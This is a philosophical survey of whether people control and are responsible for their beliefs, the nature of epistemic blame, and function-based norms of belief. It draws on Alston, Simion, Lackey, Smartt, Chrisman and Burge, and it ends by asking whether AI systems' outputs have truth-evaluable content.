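Alston still allows that beliefs can be bad. In *Concepts of Epistemic Justification* he treats "justified" as a term of evaluation, which implies that a belief is satisfactory or "in accord with the way things should be". The woman who trusts omens fails that test, whatever her duties are. Nottelmann (2013) agrees that justification isn't a matter of permission or blamelessness, but he thinks this leaves the rest of the deontological outlook, properly conceived, unaffected. People might have duties about belief even if "justified" doesn't mean that they have met them.

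### Three claims that conflict

To threaten duties of belief in general, the argument has to be wider than Alston's. Oliveira, in *Evading the Doxastic Puzzle by Deflating Epistemic Normativity*, widens it to every claim that someone ought to believe, disbelieve or suspend judgment about something. He finds each of the following plausible, although they can't all be true:

- **Doxastic deontology.** Some claims that a person ought to have a certain belief, or another such attitude, are true.
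- **Ought implies can.** If something is not within a person's effective control at a time, it is false that she ought to do it then.
- **Doxastic involuntarism.** Nobody ever has effective control over having a belief or another such attitude.

"Effective control" stands for whatever kind of control duties turn out to require, and much of the dispute is about what kind that is.

Ernest Sosa and Allan Hazlett are among those who deny that there are true "oughts" of belief. Oliveira lists Papineau with them, though Papineau allows moral and personal ones. Philippe Chuard, Nicholas Southwood and Conor McHugh deny that we must control our beliefs for such "oughts" to apply. Sharon Ryan, Matthias Steup and Brian Weatherson hold that we do control our beliefs, or control them well enough.

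Oliveira keeps all three claims by interpreting "ought to believe" as ranking a state of affairs by some standard, as in "the clock ought to strike", rather than as placing a demand on anyone. Feldman (2008) had similarly argued that a familiar kind of evaluation applies to beliefs we don't control and is enough to make some "ought" sentences true.

According to Oliveira, this solution implies that there are no reasons to believe anything, which its defenders tend to overlook. He assumes that people must do whatever they have most reason to do. If there is never a belief that someone must have, then nobody ever has decisive reason for one. But suppose a detective has some reason to think the butler guilty and some reason to think him innocent, and neither is decisive. Then, Oliveira argues, she has decisive reason to suspend judgment, and since that is also an attitude, there is an attitude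 she must adopt. She can avoid every such requirement only if she has no reasons at all. (A critic could reply that reasons sometimes leave two attitudes equally open.) Oliveira adds in a footnote that people might not be responsible for their beliefs either, because it is hard to see how we could blame someone for a belief she had no reason not to hold.

He accepts this consequence, and suggests that epistemologists could talk about evidence without treating it as a reason to do anything. The Harvard handout draws the opposite conclusion from much the same result. If "ought" implies voluntary control, the same considerations suggest that "has a reason to" does too, in which case nobody has a reason to believe anything. The handout takes this as grounds for doubting Alston's principle. The doubt seems fair, since the detective's fingerprint evidence looks like a good reason, but it leaves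 open what kind of control, if any, should replace the voluntary kind.

### Control as responsiveness to reasons

One candidate is the capacity to respond to reasons. When I raise my arm to hail a taxi, I act for a reason. On a popular model, which Kearl describes in *Epistemic Control Without Voluntarism*, an intention connects the reason to the movement by starting the movement and keeping it going. Beliefs also respond to reasons, but a detective who learns that the butler was abroad on the night of the crime stops suspecting him without needing an intention to change her mind. McHugh, Pamela Hieronymi and Jennifer Lackey think that responding in this way makes someone an epistemic agent. More exactly, an epistemic agent is a being that can act, in a sense broad enough to include believing, in ways that are at least minimally responsive to epistemic reasons.

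In *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, Simion lists some advantages of the view. The view explains why she is an epistemic agent and her thermometer isn't. It also allows degrees of agency, so a three-year-old can be less of an agent than her mother and less responsible for what she believes. And it undercuts Alston's survey of the kinds of control, since all of them involve bringing about a belief because one wants to have it. If responsiveness is enough, being unable to believe something obviously false is not a handicap and may even be a sign that the capacity works.

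Lackey uses the idea of epistemic agency to explain what is wrong with some police methods. On her account, people exercise this agency in what they say when their statements respond to reasons or evidence. *Criminal Epistemic Injustice* (2023) describes interrogators who keep suspects awake, hungry and isolated until they confess. Lackey says this bypasses the suspects' agency, because it gets a confession without giving them evidence about what they did or engaging their ability to weigh evidence. Other interrogators exploit a suspect's agency by lying about the evidence, so that an innocent man who trusts the police reasons his way to the conclusion that he must be guilty. A threat of execution subverts a suspect's agency by leaving him no reasonable alternative to confessing.

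Simion objects that Lackey's account makes it hard to tell bad exercises of agency from a lack of agency. In Simion's example, George, a sexist, believes his colleague Dan, a non-expert and notorious liar on the subject, over his colleague Anna, an expert. On Lackey's account, George's belief doesn't express his epistemic agency because it doesn't respond to the evidence. A confession made under police torture doesn't express the prisoner's agency either. Yet George's mistake seems to be his own, unlike the prisoner's confession. Simion compares George with a driver who sees a child drowning and carries on to a party. We blame the driver precisely because he ignores the moral reasons to stop.

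A natural repair is to ask how the person would have responded in other circumstances, as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza did in their 1998 account of moral responsibility. Roughly, an action expresses someone's agency if it comes from a mechanism of her own that regularly recognises reasons and would lead her to act on a sufficient reason in at least some possible situation. Ordinary liars meet this condition because they are usually good at working out what the evidence supports. Simion thinks the condition includes some people it should exclude and excludes some it should include. A torture victim's general habits of speech could match a liar's exactly, so he might meet it too. Someone with a robust enough disposition to lie for no good reason would not meet it, which would make his lies less his own than an occasional liar's. Simion finds that absurd, since a stronger disposition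 to lie for no good reason can't make anyone less responsible for lying.

### Simion's reversal of the sceptical argument

Simion's larger aim is to reverse the argument from control. The sceptic argues that we are responsible for our beliefs only if believing is an exercise of agency, and that since it isn't, we are not responsible. Simion accepts the first premise but thinks it obvious that we are responsible for our beliefs, so she concludes that believing is an exercise of agency. Both arguments are valid, so which we should accept depends on whether we have better evidence that we are responsible for our beliefs or that believing is not an exercise of agency.

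Simion thinks the evidence against agency in belief is thin. Sceptics say that we can't believe at will, that believing doesn't feel like choosing, and that a belief is a state, like being tall, rather than an action, like running. Simion replies that they base their picture of agency on deliberate actions and then fault belief for not matching it. Sitting in a chair, holding a glass and wearing a hat are all states, but they involve the person's agency in a way that being tall does not. How a state began doesn't settle whether it involves agency either. A tan may result from a decision to sunbathe, but it then persists without any further involvement of the will. Someone who fell into a chair by accident may now be sitting in it as an agent.

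The comparison works against the claim that no state can involve agency, but it gives less support to the claim that belief does. Sitting plausibly involves agency, unlike being tall, because the sitter can get up. I can't stop believing that it's raining while I watch the rain, so by that standard belief is more like being tall. Simion would need some other feature that sitting and believing share, and the obvious candidate, responsiveness to reasons, is part of the view she is trying to improve on.

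Her own proposal, Exercise Minimalism, requires the capacity but not its successful use. An action or state is an exercise of someone's epistemic agency if and only if epistemic norms govern it and she has an *unobstructed* capacity to respond to the reasons those norms generate. A virtuoso pianist under water still has the capacity to play, but the water obstructs it. Drugs, exhaustion and torture can obstruct a capacity from within. Nothing obstructs the ordinary liar's capacity, so his lies are exercises of agency, though poor ones. The tortured man's confession is not an exercise of agency, whereas the man whom the police deceived does exercise his agency, but on false information.

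George's case is a problem for this proposal. Simion says that his bias obstructs his capacity to respond to what women tell him, and she accepts that his belief is therefore not an exercise of his epistemic agency. She still holds him responsible, because he acquired the bias through earlier exercises of agency, much as a man who locks himself in his car on seeing a drowning child is responsible for not helping.

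But Simion objected that Lackey's account doesn't count George's belief as an expression of his agency, and Simion's own account doesn't count it as an exercise of his agency either. If tracing his responsibility back to earlier conduct solves the problem, Lackey could do the same. The reversal is also in difficulty, because Simion's conditional says that if we are responsible for our beliefs, they are exercises of agency, and in her account George is responsible for a belief that isn't one. She could weaken the conditional to say that responsibility for a belief requires agency either in the belief or somewhere in its history. That is more plausible, but then our responsibility for our beliefs no longer shows that believing is an exercise of agency. People could be responsible for their beliefs because they sometimes read carelessly or indulge their prejudices, and Alston never denied that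 they do.

George might also have picked up his bias at age six from everyone around him. Then there may be no earlier exercise of agency that we could trace his responsibility to, but his belief would be just as badly supported.

### What the criticism of beliefs is evidence for

The reversal also rests on the premise that we are responsible for our beliefs. Simion calls the evidence for this premise overwhelming. People constantly criticise bad beliefs, and those they criticise usually try to justify themselves. Someone criticised for being short, by contrast, would protest that his height was nobody's business and not up to him. *Husserl on Epistemic Agency* quotes a similar observation by the philosopher Matthew Boyle. If a man admits he has no grounds for a belief that needs them, we criticise the belief but address the criticism to *him*. Boyle explains this by saying that believing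 is itself an exercise of agency.

People also criticise others and defend themselves where there is no question of blame. If a guest tells a cook that her soup is bland, she may defend it, but he has only said that the soup isn't very good. We can test whether criticism of beliefs is more like this or more like blame by looking at believers who have an excuse, since a good excuse normally makes blame inappropriate. If I learn that someone drugged my colleague's coffee, I will stop reproaching him for his wild theory about the accounts, but I will still think the theory is unsupported, and I won't rely on it. The criticism that remains is evaluation, and it makes up a large part of what Simion cites.

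We ask people to justify their beliefs, but we don't ask a thermometer to justify its reading or a person to justify a tan. Asking makes sense only if the believer can give grounds for the belief and drop it when those grounds fail. The practice therefore supports the claim that people are answerable for their beliefs, in the sense that it's fair to ask for their reasons. It is much less clear whether the practice also shows that people deserve blame when they have no good answer.

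Buckley (2025), in *On the Relevance of Self-Disclosure for Epistemic Responsibility*, argues that we hold people epistemically responsible even when their beliefs disclose nothing objectionable about their "doxastic self", though such disclosure can matter. Buckley therefore rejects the general claim that critics of a belief are really judging the person's character, although that claim fits George, whose belief reveals his contempt for women. This helps Simion, because it means that talk of responsibility for belief isn't just disguised moral disapproval.

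Pascal Engel holds that being responsible for beliefs means obeying norms and doesn't require being an epistemic agent. In *Epistemic responsibility without epistemic agency*, he examines "Kantian" views, which give believers a distinctive kind of agency and responsibility, and argues against tying epistemic responsibility to the ordinary notion of agency. He accepts Simion's premise that we are responsible for our beliefs but resists her conclusion by rejecting the conditional that links them.

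It is hard to say what "obeying" a norm means without an agent. It has to mean more than conforming, or a stopped clock would obey the norm of telling the right time twice a day. Grammar may offer something between conforming and acting as an agent. Fluent speakers follow rules that they never chose and mostly couldn't state, and they correct themselves when they slip. Believers may respond to evidence in a similar way, since they correct themselves without deciding to. This would be enough to make them answerable for their beliefs but not obviously enough to make them blameworthy, so Engel may mean less by "responsible" than Simion does. If Simion needs only Engel's sense, her premise is secure but doesn't lead to agency. If she needs the sense that includes blame, she has to show that a purely epistemic failing can be blameworthy.

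### Whether there is such a thing as epistemic blame

Blaming someone involves more than judging that they did badly. Hieronymi says that blame has a "depth, force or sting" that is missing when someone tells you that your singing was flat. Epistemic blame would have this quality and concern a purely epistemic failing. *Epistemic Blame*, a survey of the debate, gives the example of Susan, who blames her colleague Max for investigating Prince Harry's love life by reading only unreliable tabloids. Max has done nothing obviously immoral, so if Susan is right to blame him, her blame is probably not moral. By contrast, Toni blames her sister Tara for coming to believe that there is no point in respecting other people's feelings. Toni's blame concerns a belief, but it is naturally understood as moral.

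Epistemologists use the notion of responsibility for belief to explain why some unjustified beliefs seem worse than others. Suppose one man believes something false through wishful thinking and another believes it because a skilful liar deceived him. Those who think only true beliefs can be justified have to call both beliefs unjustified, yet the two men don't seem to be in the same position. The usual explanation is that the wishful thinker is blameworthy and the deceived man is not. Williamson similarly holds that a brain in a vat violates the norm of believing only what one knows when it believes it has hands, but does so blamelessly.

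There are several accounts of what epistemic blame is. Some philosophers identify it with resentment or indignation, which seem too strong for most epistemic mistakes. Jessica Brown holds that a person who blames someone believes that he has culpably violated an epistemic norm, wishes that he hadn't, and is therefore disposed to do things like reproach him or demand his reasons. A possible counterexample, raised in the survey, is a person who is delighted by a rival's blunder and blames him anyway. Cameron Boult's account starts from the expectations that members of a community have of one another as sources of information. If I judge that your dogmatism about the climate falls short of those expectations and I stop taking your word on the subject, then under certain conditions that judgment and loss of trust constitute blame. Adam Piovarchy starts from the purpose of blame. People dislike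 being blamed, and in learning to avoid it they become more sensitive to epistemic reasons.

Smartt, in *Scepticism about Epistemic Blame*, argues that none of this amounts to a special kind of blame. He answers Boult with Sinan Dogramaci's theory of why we evaluate beliefs. If I call Amy's belief about which berries are poisonous irrational, I warn others not to rely on her about berries and put some pressure on her to do better. Boult and others want epistemic blame to withdraw trust and encourage better thinking, but Smartt thinks evaluations like this already do both, so blame would add nothing. He also argues that withdrawing trust is distinct from blame, because we should trust some people less without blaming them. His examples are people who believe a lot of nonsense, including a four-year-old, someone who grew up in a cult, someone with a serious cognitive impairment, and someone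 whose morning coffee was drugged.

Boult could answer that withdrawing trust is blame only when it responds to a disappointed expectation, and nobody expected a four-year-old to be a reliable informant. That reply doesn't cover the man with the drugged coffee, because we did expect better of him. To handle his case, Boult would have to say that blaming also involves judging the failing culpable. That judgment would then be what makes the response a form of blame, which the loss of trust was meant to explain.

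The argument that blame is idle seems weaker to the extent that two practices can serve the same purpose, as fines and disapproving looks both discourage littering. Dogramaci also says that epistemic evaluation has a "brutish kind of force", which makes it less clear that evaluation lacks the sting that Smartt attributes only to blame.

Smartt's objections to Brown concern what we actually feel. Suppose a friend never saves, keeps borrowing and sabotages every project he starts. I believe he has violated norms of prudence, I wish he hadn't, and I'm inclined to tell him to pull himself together. By Brown's criteria, this looks like a distinct kind of blame, prudential blame, which Smartt finds implausible. Smartt also cites the philosopher David Lewis's admission that he once believed Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly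 parallel. These beliefs clearly violate a norm of consistency, but hardly anyone wishes, with any real feeling, that Lewis had done better.

Some epistemic failings do make people angry. Smartt says he reacts quite differently to a student who ignores the evidence in an essay and a politician who ignores it when defending delay on climate change. He thinks the extra anger comes from the harm the politician might do, so the blame is not purely epistemic. This is plausible but hard to test, because epistemic failings that people care about usually have practical consequences too. Smartt has at least shown that blame is not our normal response to bad beliefs as such, since errors like Lewis's street map are much more typical than errors like the politician's.

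If Smartt is right, ordinary adults are no more epistemically to blame for their epistemic faults than infants or machines are. A person who believes against her evidence has a defective belief, and other people can say so and rely on her less, but there is no further question of whether she is epistemically to blame. Smartt doesn't call her "blameless" either, because without epistemic blame there is nothing to excuse her from. Williamson could then no longer excuse the brain in the vat, as he usually does, but he could still judge its belief defective. People could also still be blamed morally and professionally. For example, a client and a court can blame an attorney who lets them down by citing an unverified case.

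Even if Smartt is wrong, people can find fault with a belief before they decide whether to blame anyone. On Brown's account, blaming someone requires thinking that they violated an epistemic norm, and on Boult's it requires thinking that they fell short of an ideal. Both accounts therefore need a standard for beliefs that blame doesn't supply. On the theories that call his belief unjustified, the victim of the skilful liar falls short of such a standard, but nobody blames him.

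Simion could accept this and still insist that epistemic fault requires a capacity to respond to evidence. The man in the cult and the man with the drugged coffee both have that capacity, even if something obstructs it, and the four-year-old is acquiring it. These cases show that a believer can be at fault without being to blame, but not that a believer who lacks the capacity altogether can be at fault.

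## Norms that hold without a responsible agent

Something that can't respond to reasons at all can still be in a state it ought not to be in. *Believing as We Ought and the Democratic Route to Knowledge* (Chrisman, 2020) gives the example of human intestines, which ought to keep a pH between 4.0 and 7.0. This norm applies even though intestines don't choose their pH. People can influence it through what they eat, but the claim isn't dietary advice. An intestine outside that range is in poor condition even if nobody could have prevented it.

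If some norms of belief are like this, Alston's argument from control doesn't affect them. But we still need to know what makes a standard a norm, since many aren't. To borrow another of Chrisman's examples, we could sort people by whether they are as tall as George Clooney, but the shorter ones wouldn't have failed at anything. It would be different if they ought to be that tall to play the lead in a film. Chrisman admits that he doesn't know what makes an evaluative standard normative in general. For belief, philosophers have looked for the answer in the practices of communities and the functions of mental states.

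### Ought-to-be norms and the people who uphold them

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished rules of criticism, which are about how things ought to be, from rules of action, which are about what someone ought to do. He called them ought-to-bes and ought-to-dos. That a clock ought to strike on the hour is an ought-to-be. O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, explains how Sellars applied the idea to perception. Other things being equal, English speakers ought to respond to a red apple with the thought "this apple is red". This thought comes from a reliable habit that other speakers reinforce, not from inference. A two-year-old who calls the apple green falls short of the rule even though she can't understand it yet.

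Adults who correct a child can follow a rule of action, which is to teach children to say "red" when they see red things. Similarly, if a clock ought to strike on the hour, whoever looks after it ought to make it do so if they can. In *Ought to Believe*, Chrisman extends this connection to the believer's epistemic community, the people with whom she shares information. If students ought to believe that Kant wrote the *Critique of Pure Reason*, their professor has a reason to teach them this, even though the students can't believe it at will.

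How social this makes epistemic norms depends on whether the students' ignorance is a defect independently of anyone's duty to correct it. It may be, in which case it gives the professor something to fix, as a leaking roof does for a landlord. Alternatively, the claim about the students may only describe the duties of people like the professor. "You ought to believe p" would then be an indirect instruction to agents, and the norm would need several responsible agents instead of none.

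To test this, suppose a toddler is the only survivor of a shipwreck and is sure that some poisonous berries are safe because they look like sweets. She is too young to investigate, and nobody else will ever reach the island. Nobody can correct her belief, so nobody has a duty to, but the belief seems just as bad as it would be in a nursery. Plausibly, then, anyone who can correct a belief like hers ought to do so because the belief is defective.

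Chrisman came to worry that if claims about belief get their force from rules for inquirers and teachers, his earlier proposal may collapse into the view that people control their beliefs only indirectly, through what they do to acquire them. He responds by making the norms more social. His model is Jean-Jacques Rousseau's idea that people gain a new kind of freedom by accepting shared rules. People see the world from different places and have different expertise, so they need standards for settling conflicts between their views in order to combine what they know. What someone ought to believe then depends on which standards would improve the community's understanding of the world. These standards don't guide people as they form beliefs, since they form most of them automatically. But people can choose whether to pass on what they believe, check it against shared records, or ask others about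 their own biases.

This explains why one person's error matters to others, but a thought experiment of Papineau's suggests that the explanation is incomplete. He imagines "schmelievers", who have states that track the truth, respond to perception and guide action just as beliefs do, but whose society has no general requirement that such states be true. A schmeliever who mistakes a wax apple for a real one violates no standard of his community, yet his state misrepresents what is in front of him, just as ours would. If that is a failure, it must be because of something about the state itself.

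### Burge on the functions of belief

The American philosopher Tyler Burge, in *Entitlement*, traces failures like this to the functions of mental states. He defines norms as standards for success, or for contributing to success, in fulfilling a function, purpose or goal. He thinks that beliefs don't literally have purposes or goals, and that the popular idea that belief "aims" at truth is at best a metaphor. But beliefs can have functions. His argument that being true is one of them runs roughly as follows:

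1. A false belief necessarily fails in some respect as a belief.
2. A false belief need not fail in any practical respect, since falsehoods can be useful and truths can be harmful.
3. All biological functions are practical, because they contribute to surviving long enough to reproduce.
4. So false beliefs necessarily fail to fulfil a function that is neither practical nor biological.

Burge calls this the representational function of belief. Papineau illustrates the second step with the example of John, who has an untreatable cancer but feels well. John is confident that he doesn't have it, so he avoids the test. His false belief serves him well in practice, since it spares him a lot of distress and changes nothing else, but it fails as a belief by Burge's standard.

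By the same reasoning, perceptual states have the function of being accurate, and inferences have the function of preserving truth. The reasoning doesn't extend to everything that can be true or false. A supposition made for the sake of argument can be false without failing as a supposition, and a false proposition that nobody has ever considered has not failed at all.

Beliefs are subject to standards besides truth. A lucky guess can fulfil the representational function, but Burge sees nothing *epistemically* good in a true belief formed in a bad way. To find out whether a further feature is part of a belief's function, he asks whether every belief that lacks it is thereby defective as a belief. He thinks that a belief with no support is defective in this way, but that a belief can fall short of knowledge without being defective. Suppose you know that nine-tenths of the balls in a bowl are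 red, and you correctly believe that the next ball drawn at random will be red. You may not have known that it would be, but nothing was wrong with your belief.

He then adds that a belief has the function of being held at a strength suited to its support. This is the nearest he comes to a norm of calibration. He states it in words, but credences can make it exact. In the case of the bowl, the suitable credence that the ball is red is 0.9. If the ball turns out to be green, your credence was inaccurate but still the right one to have.

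Credences can fit the evidence without being calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a prankster secretly replaces the bowl with one in which only 60% of the balls are red. Your evidence still supports 0.9, but over many draws you will be right about 60% of the time, which is System A's record. Someone in System C's position who gave every answer a credence of 0.6 would stay perfectly calibrated, but her evidence is strong for half of the answers and weak for the rest, so none of her credences would fit the evidence. This can happen because calibration is a property of a series of beliefs, whereas Burge's standards apply to each belief individually. He explicitly makes no claim about what is good for a person's beliefs as a whole.

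The standards also rise with the believer's abilities. A belief is defective if the believer doesn't give due weight to accessible information that counts against it. Burge thinks that if someone can reflect on her own beliefs, her belief is also deficient if she doesn't deliberate when deliberation would bear on it. A dog's belief can't be deficient for that reason. This standard comes close to a norm for agents, since deliberating is something people do. But the defect is still in the belief, and whether we should blame the person for it is a separate question.

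"Warrant" is Burge's term for the good standing a belief needs to count as knowledge. A belief has warrant only if it comes from the believer's own competence, and that competence must tend to produce true beliefs of that kind. This tendency must come from how the competence is related to what the beliefs are about, not from accident. The competence must also be working well on the occasion. Perception through glasses counts as part of a person's competence, but the contribution of a truth-finding machine would not count if a benevolent scientist had secretly connected her to it. Two people could therefore have equally accurate beliefs even though only one person's beliefs have warrant.

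A belief can be warranted without resting on reasons. Burge calls this kind of warrant entitlement, and he calls warrant through reasons justification. A toddler who sees a red ball and believes that it is there has an entitlement. In *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, Graham and Pedersen (2020) describe the norms involved as natural norms. Believers needn't represent them, endorse them or use them as guides, and the functions behind them don't depend on what the believer wants, so an animal or an infant can meet or fail them.

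### True or false, sound or defective

A system that is working properly can still produce a false belief if its circumstances are misleading. Burge calls this brute error, and says that neither the system nor the individual is at fault. Every system that relies on perception can make this kind of error. So whether a belief is true and whether its source is working properly are separate questions. The table gives the four combinations for a woman who believes there is an apple on the table.

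| | Her perception works properly | Her perception malfunctions |
|---|---|---|
| There is an apple | She sees it in good light. Her belief is true and warranted, and would normally be knowledge. | A fever makes her hallucinate an apple, and there happens to be one under a cloth. Her belief is true but unwarranted. |
| There is no apple | She sees a perfect wax copy. Her belief is false but warranted, which makes it a brute error. | A fever makes her hallucinate an apple on an empty table. Her belief is false and unwarranted. |

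She is not to blame in any of these cases, because she did not choose the fever or the wax. The table therefore contains two kinds of fault, falsity and malfunction, and no one is responsible for either.

Accuracy scores distinguish the rows but not the columns. If she is 90% sure each time, her Brier penalty depends only on whether there is an apple, whatever the state of her eyes. We can learn a little more from a long record. System A's forty wrong answers are strong evidence of a mismatch somewhere, but not necessarily inside the system. A shopper with perfect eyesight who was 90% sure of every apple would do just as badly in a shop where 40% of the apples were wax.

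### The brain in the vat

Philosophers usually discuss a more extreme version of the wax shop. Kidnappers remove a woman's brain while she sleeps and connect it to a computer that gives it the experiences of an ordinary day. Nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are now false. If she holds each false belief with a credence of 0.99, she incurs a Brier penalty of about 0.98 for each. But many people have a strong intuition that her beliefs are as warranted as they were yesterday, because she is responding to her experiences exactly as she did then.

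The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* traces this "new evil demon problem" to a 1983 paper by Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen. The case counts against simple reliabilism, the view that a process gives warrant only where it reliably leads to true beliefs. In *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?*, Graham (2019) contrasts simple reliabilism with the view that perceptual experiences support beliefs by their nature, however often they mislead. The second view gives the intuitive verdict that warrant persists in demon worlds, but Graham thinks it leaves the connection between warrant and truth unexplained.

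Some reliabilists reply that the woman in the vat is blameless but has no warrant. This reply would not suit an account of norms without responsible agents, because it explains what is good about her beliefs by appeal to blame. It also misses a difference between believers who are equally blameless and unreliable. Suppose the kidnappers do the same to two toddlers, one with healthy vision and one whose damaged visual cortex makes her see shapes that the computer never sent. Both are blameless, and nearly all their beliefs are false, but only the one with healthy vision is forming beliefs as she should. A theory of proper functioning can explain this difference, while a theory based only on reliability and blame can't.

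Another explanation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Fred Dretske, is that we are entitled to beliefs we can't help forming, and the woman in the vat can't resist hers any more than we can resist ours. We lose the entitlement if a responsible believer would have avoided the belief, for instance by heeding a warning that what looked like a computer screen was only a poster. The account therefore still relies on a responsible agent as the standard for what someone may believe. Critics also object that being irresistible has no obvious connection with being true.

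Graham describes Burge's own answer as a form of reliabilism tied to normal circumstances. If a perceptual state is reliably accurate in normal circumstances when the perceiver's system is working normally, beliefs that she properly bases on it are warranted in *all* circumstances, as long as her system is still working normally. The visual systems of the woman in the vat and the shopper among the wax apples meet these conditions, so their beliefs remain warranted.

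It isn't obvious why reliability in one place should count in another. A compass that works well in open country may point the wrong way beside a hidden magnet, and its good record elsewhere doesn't help anyone using it there. Graham challenges every theory that picks out a special set of circumstances with this question, including those of Alvin Goldman and Ernest Sosa. Such a theory can give the right verdicts without explaining them.

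Graham credits Burge with facing the question directly. Burge's answer relies on the nature of perceptual states, which represent, say, red and round things because of how states of that type acquired the capacity to represent properties in the environment. For a state to contribute to warrant, reliability must be associated with its nature in this way, and the woman has the same kinds of state in the vat. But Burge also accepts that perceptual states need not be reliable even in normal circumstances, so their nature can't guarantee reliability, and it provides none in the vat. Graham concludes that Burge's explanation falls short, though he thinks a better one is available within Burge's general approach.

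### Functions from history and the function of producing knowledge

Graham's own approach ties function to history. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is what earlier hearts did that explains why there are hearts today. A surgeon can keep a donor heart beating in a machine, where it circulates nothing useful to anyone. It isn't fulfilling its function, but there is nothing wrong with it, since it works in the way that hearts worked when they were doing their job. If our perceptual systems exist because they gave our ancestors true beliefs, the brain in the vat is in a similar position. It works as it should and fails to get the result. On this account, warrant persists in the vat because it consists in working properly, and history settles what that is. The kidnapped woman's brain has the right history. (A brain that had never had any connection with the wider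 world would be a different matter, and Graham doesn't grant that such a thing is possible.)

The main difficulty is that evolution selects for usefulness, which is why Burge does not equate representational functions with biological ones. Suppose a rabbit runs from every rustle in the grass, and one rustle in twenty is a fox. Its alarm is usually false, but running takes little energy, so rabbits with such alarms survive. A purely historical account may imply that a false alarm fulfills its function, whereas for Burge each false alarm that represents a fox is a failure.

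A defender of the historical account of function can reply that beliefs differ from alarms. Papineau, who also explains biological functions by past selection, observes that each desire has a particular result to bring about, such as getting food, but that beliefs have no results of their own. They help satisfy whichever desires are active, and to do that they need to carry information about the environment. A state that has to serve many purposes can't easily do so by erring in one convenient direction. This is a good reason to think that truth is part of the biological function of ordinary beliefs. Chrisman doubts that this argument covers moral, religious, philosophical and purely mathematical beliefs, many of which don't seem to be for satisfying desires. Papineau points out that biological design isn't only genetic, and that learning and culture can also select traits for their effects,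 but extending this to a belief about prime numbers would take a lot of work.

The historical account also has an odd consequence for things without a past. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by pure chance, an exact duplicate of a person. Nothing selected the duplicate's visual system for anything, so it has no function and can't malfunction, even if it gives the creature nothing but nonsense. Burge's account doesn't clearly do better, because the creature's states would also lack the history that gives perceptual states their content. (Whether the training of an AI system is the right sort of history is a further question.)

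Simion disagrees with Burge about what the function is. She argues that our perceptual belief-forming system has the function of producing knowledge, not merely truth, and derives our entitlement to perceptual beliefs from this. Her claim is compatible with Burge's bowl of balls example, in which your belief that the ball would be red was in order although it wasn't knowledge. The example concerns the function of a *belief*, whereas her claim concerns the function of the *system* that produces beliefs. Similarly, a factory may have the function of making clocks that keep good time for years, even if a clock isn't broken just because it runs well for only a month.

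Burge doubts that the claim about systems is literally true of any of them. He regards knowledge as an achievement that *over*-fulfils the functions of belief, as a vigorous heart pumps blood better than survival requires. The disagreement matters for lucky successes. Suppose a forecaster with no special information gives a 90% chance of red each time, and the ball is red. If truth and fitting support are the only functions, nothing has fallen short. If the function is to produce knowledge, the forecaster's method has failed even when the answer is right and the confidence is exactly what the evidence warrants. That seems too strict for judging figures that are supposed to convey uncertainty, since we want a forecast of 90% precisely when we don't know the answer.

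### Whether a function is enough for a norm

Papineau denies that believing something false is a special sort of wrong. Suppose someone has a false opinion about the number of blades of grass on Papineau's lawn, will never act on it and will never tell anyone. Papineau sees nothing wrong with this, because no moral, personal or aesthetic value is at stake, as one would be if a doctor were wrong about how to cure her patients. He compares words like "unjustified" with a chess commentator's "best move". If you don't care about winning and a win would badly upset your opponent, the best move isn't necessarily the one you ought to make.

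Someone who accepts ought-to-be norms can agree with almost all of this. The move is still the best one in that position, whatever the players ought to do. Likewise, the opinion about the grass misrepresents the lawn, even though the person who holds it has no duty to count. Papineau asks his opponents how bad a false belief must be, if it is a wrong of its own, to outweigh the distress that John avoids by not taking the test. An ought-to-be norm doesn't require this weighing, because John's belief is defective even if he is better off with it.

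Philosophers still disagree about how much such a verdict matters. Burge calls every fulfilment of a function a good, in a broad sense, even if nobody cares about it. Papineau accepts talk of biological "norms" but warns against inferring from them how people ought to act. Some human hormones have the function of making people aggressive when they compete, but it doesn't follow that people ought to be aggressive. This seems right, and it means that a function can't by itself give anyone a reason to repair what has failed. If System A's figures mislead doctors, the reason to correct them is the harm to patients, and the function, if there is one, only determines what counts as correct.

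Other critics deny that belief is normative by its nature. As Papineau reports, Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi examined the principle that you ought to believe p if and only if p is true. One direction of the principle requires you to believe every truth. The other implies only that you have no obligation to believe falsehoods, so it forbids nothing. Daniel Whiting avoids both results by replacing "ought to" with "may". Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss object that no norm of this sort can guide anyone, because you would have to settle whether p is true before you could tell what the norm permits, and by then you would already have a belief about p. These are serious problems for an instruction, but a standard for states doesn't have to guide anyone, just as an intestine's proper pH doesn't guide the intestine.

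A critic can also attack the first step of Burge's argument, the claim that a false belief *fails*. Papineau treats "incorrect belief" as just another way of saying "false belief", and if he is right, Burge's claim adds nothing to saying that the belief is false. The best evidence that it does add something is the contrast with supposing. A false supposition and a false belief can have the same content, but only the belief has gone wrong. Something about believing must explain this difference. It might be a representational function that every belief has by nature, as Burge thinks, or it might be a function that beliefs acquired through selection, that of carrying information we use in acting on our desires. The contrast doesn't favor either explanation, so it supports the existence of a standard more strongly than it supports Burge's view of its source.

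A thing's function can differ from what it usually does. Very few sperm ever fertilise an egg, although that is what sperm are for. If an epidemic left everyone with cataracts, cloudy vision would be usual, but eyes would still be failing to do what they are for. A sceptic might still object that "malfunction" just means a departure from what is usual, since we do use "ought" in that way. In Chrisman's example, a forecaster says that a storm ought to reach land by nightfall, and nobody thinks the storm has failed if it arrives at midnight. The cataract case shows that "malfunction" works differently, because there the eyes fail even though their condition is usual.

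The sceptic could reply that all this is still description. On the historical account, calling an eye malfunctioning compares it with what earlier eyes did that explains why eyes exist, and both sides of the comparison are facts. A defender of that account can accept this and still use facts about the past to sort present cases into successes and failures, even when every present instance fails, and to distinguish a cataract from a wax apple when both lead to the same false belief. Burge would accept less of it, since he takes the functions of belief to follow from what belief is, not from selection. His account therefore depends on the premise that false beliefs fail as beliefs, instead of on the right kind of history.

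## Whether AI systems have states that can be true, false or well calibrated

A false belief fails because the world isn't as the belief represents it, whether the standard for belief comes from its nature or from its history. A cataract is a failure too, but nobody would call it false, since it doesn't represent anything. Something can be true or false only if it has content, meaning that the world must be a certain way for it to be true. Some philosophers deny that language models' answers have any content.

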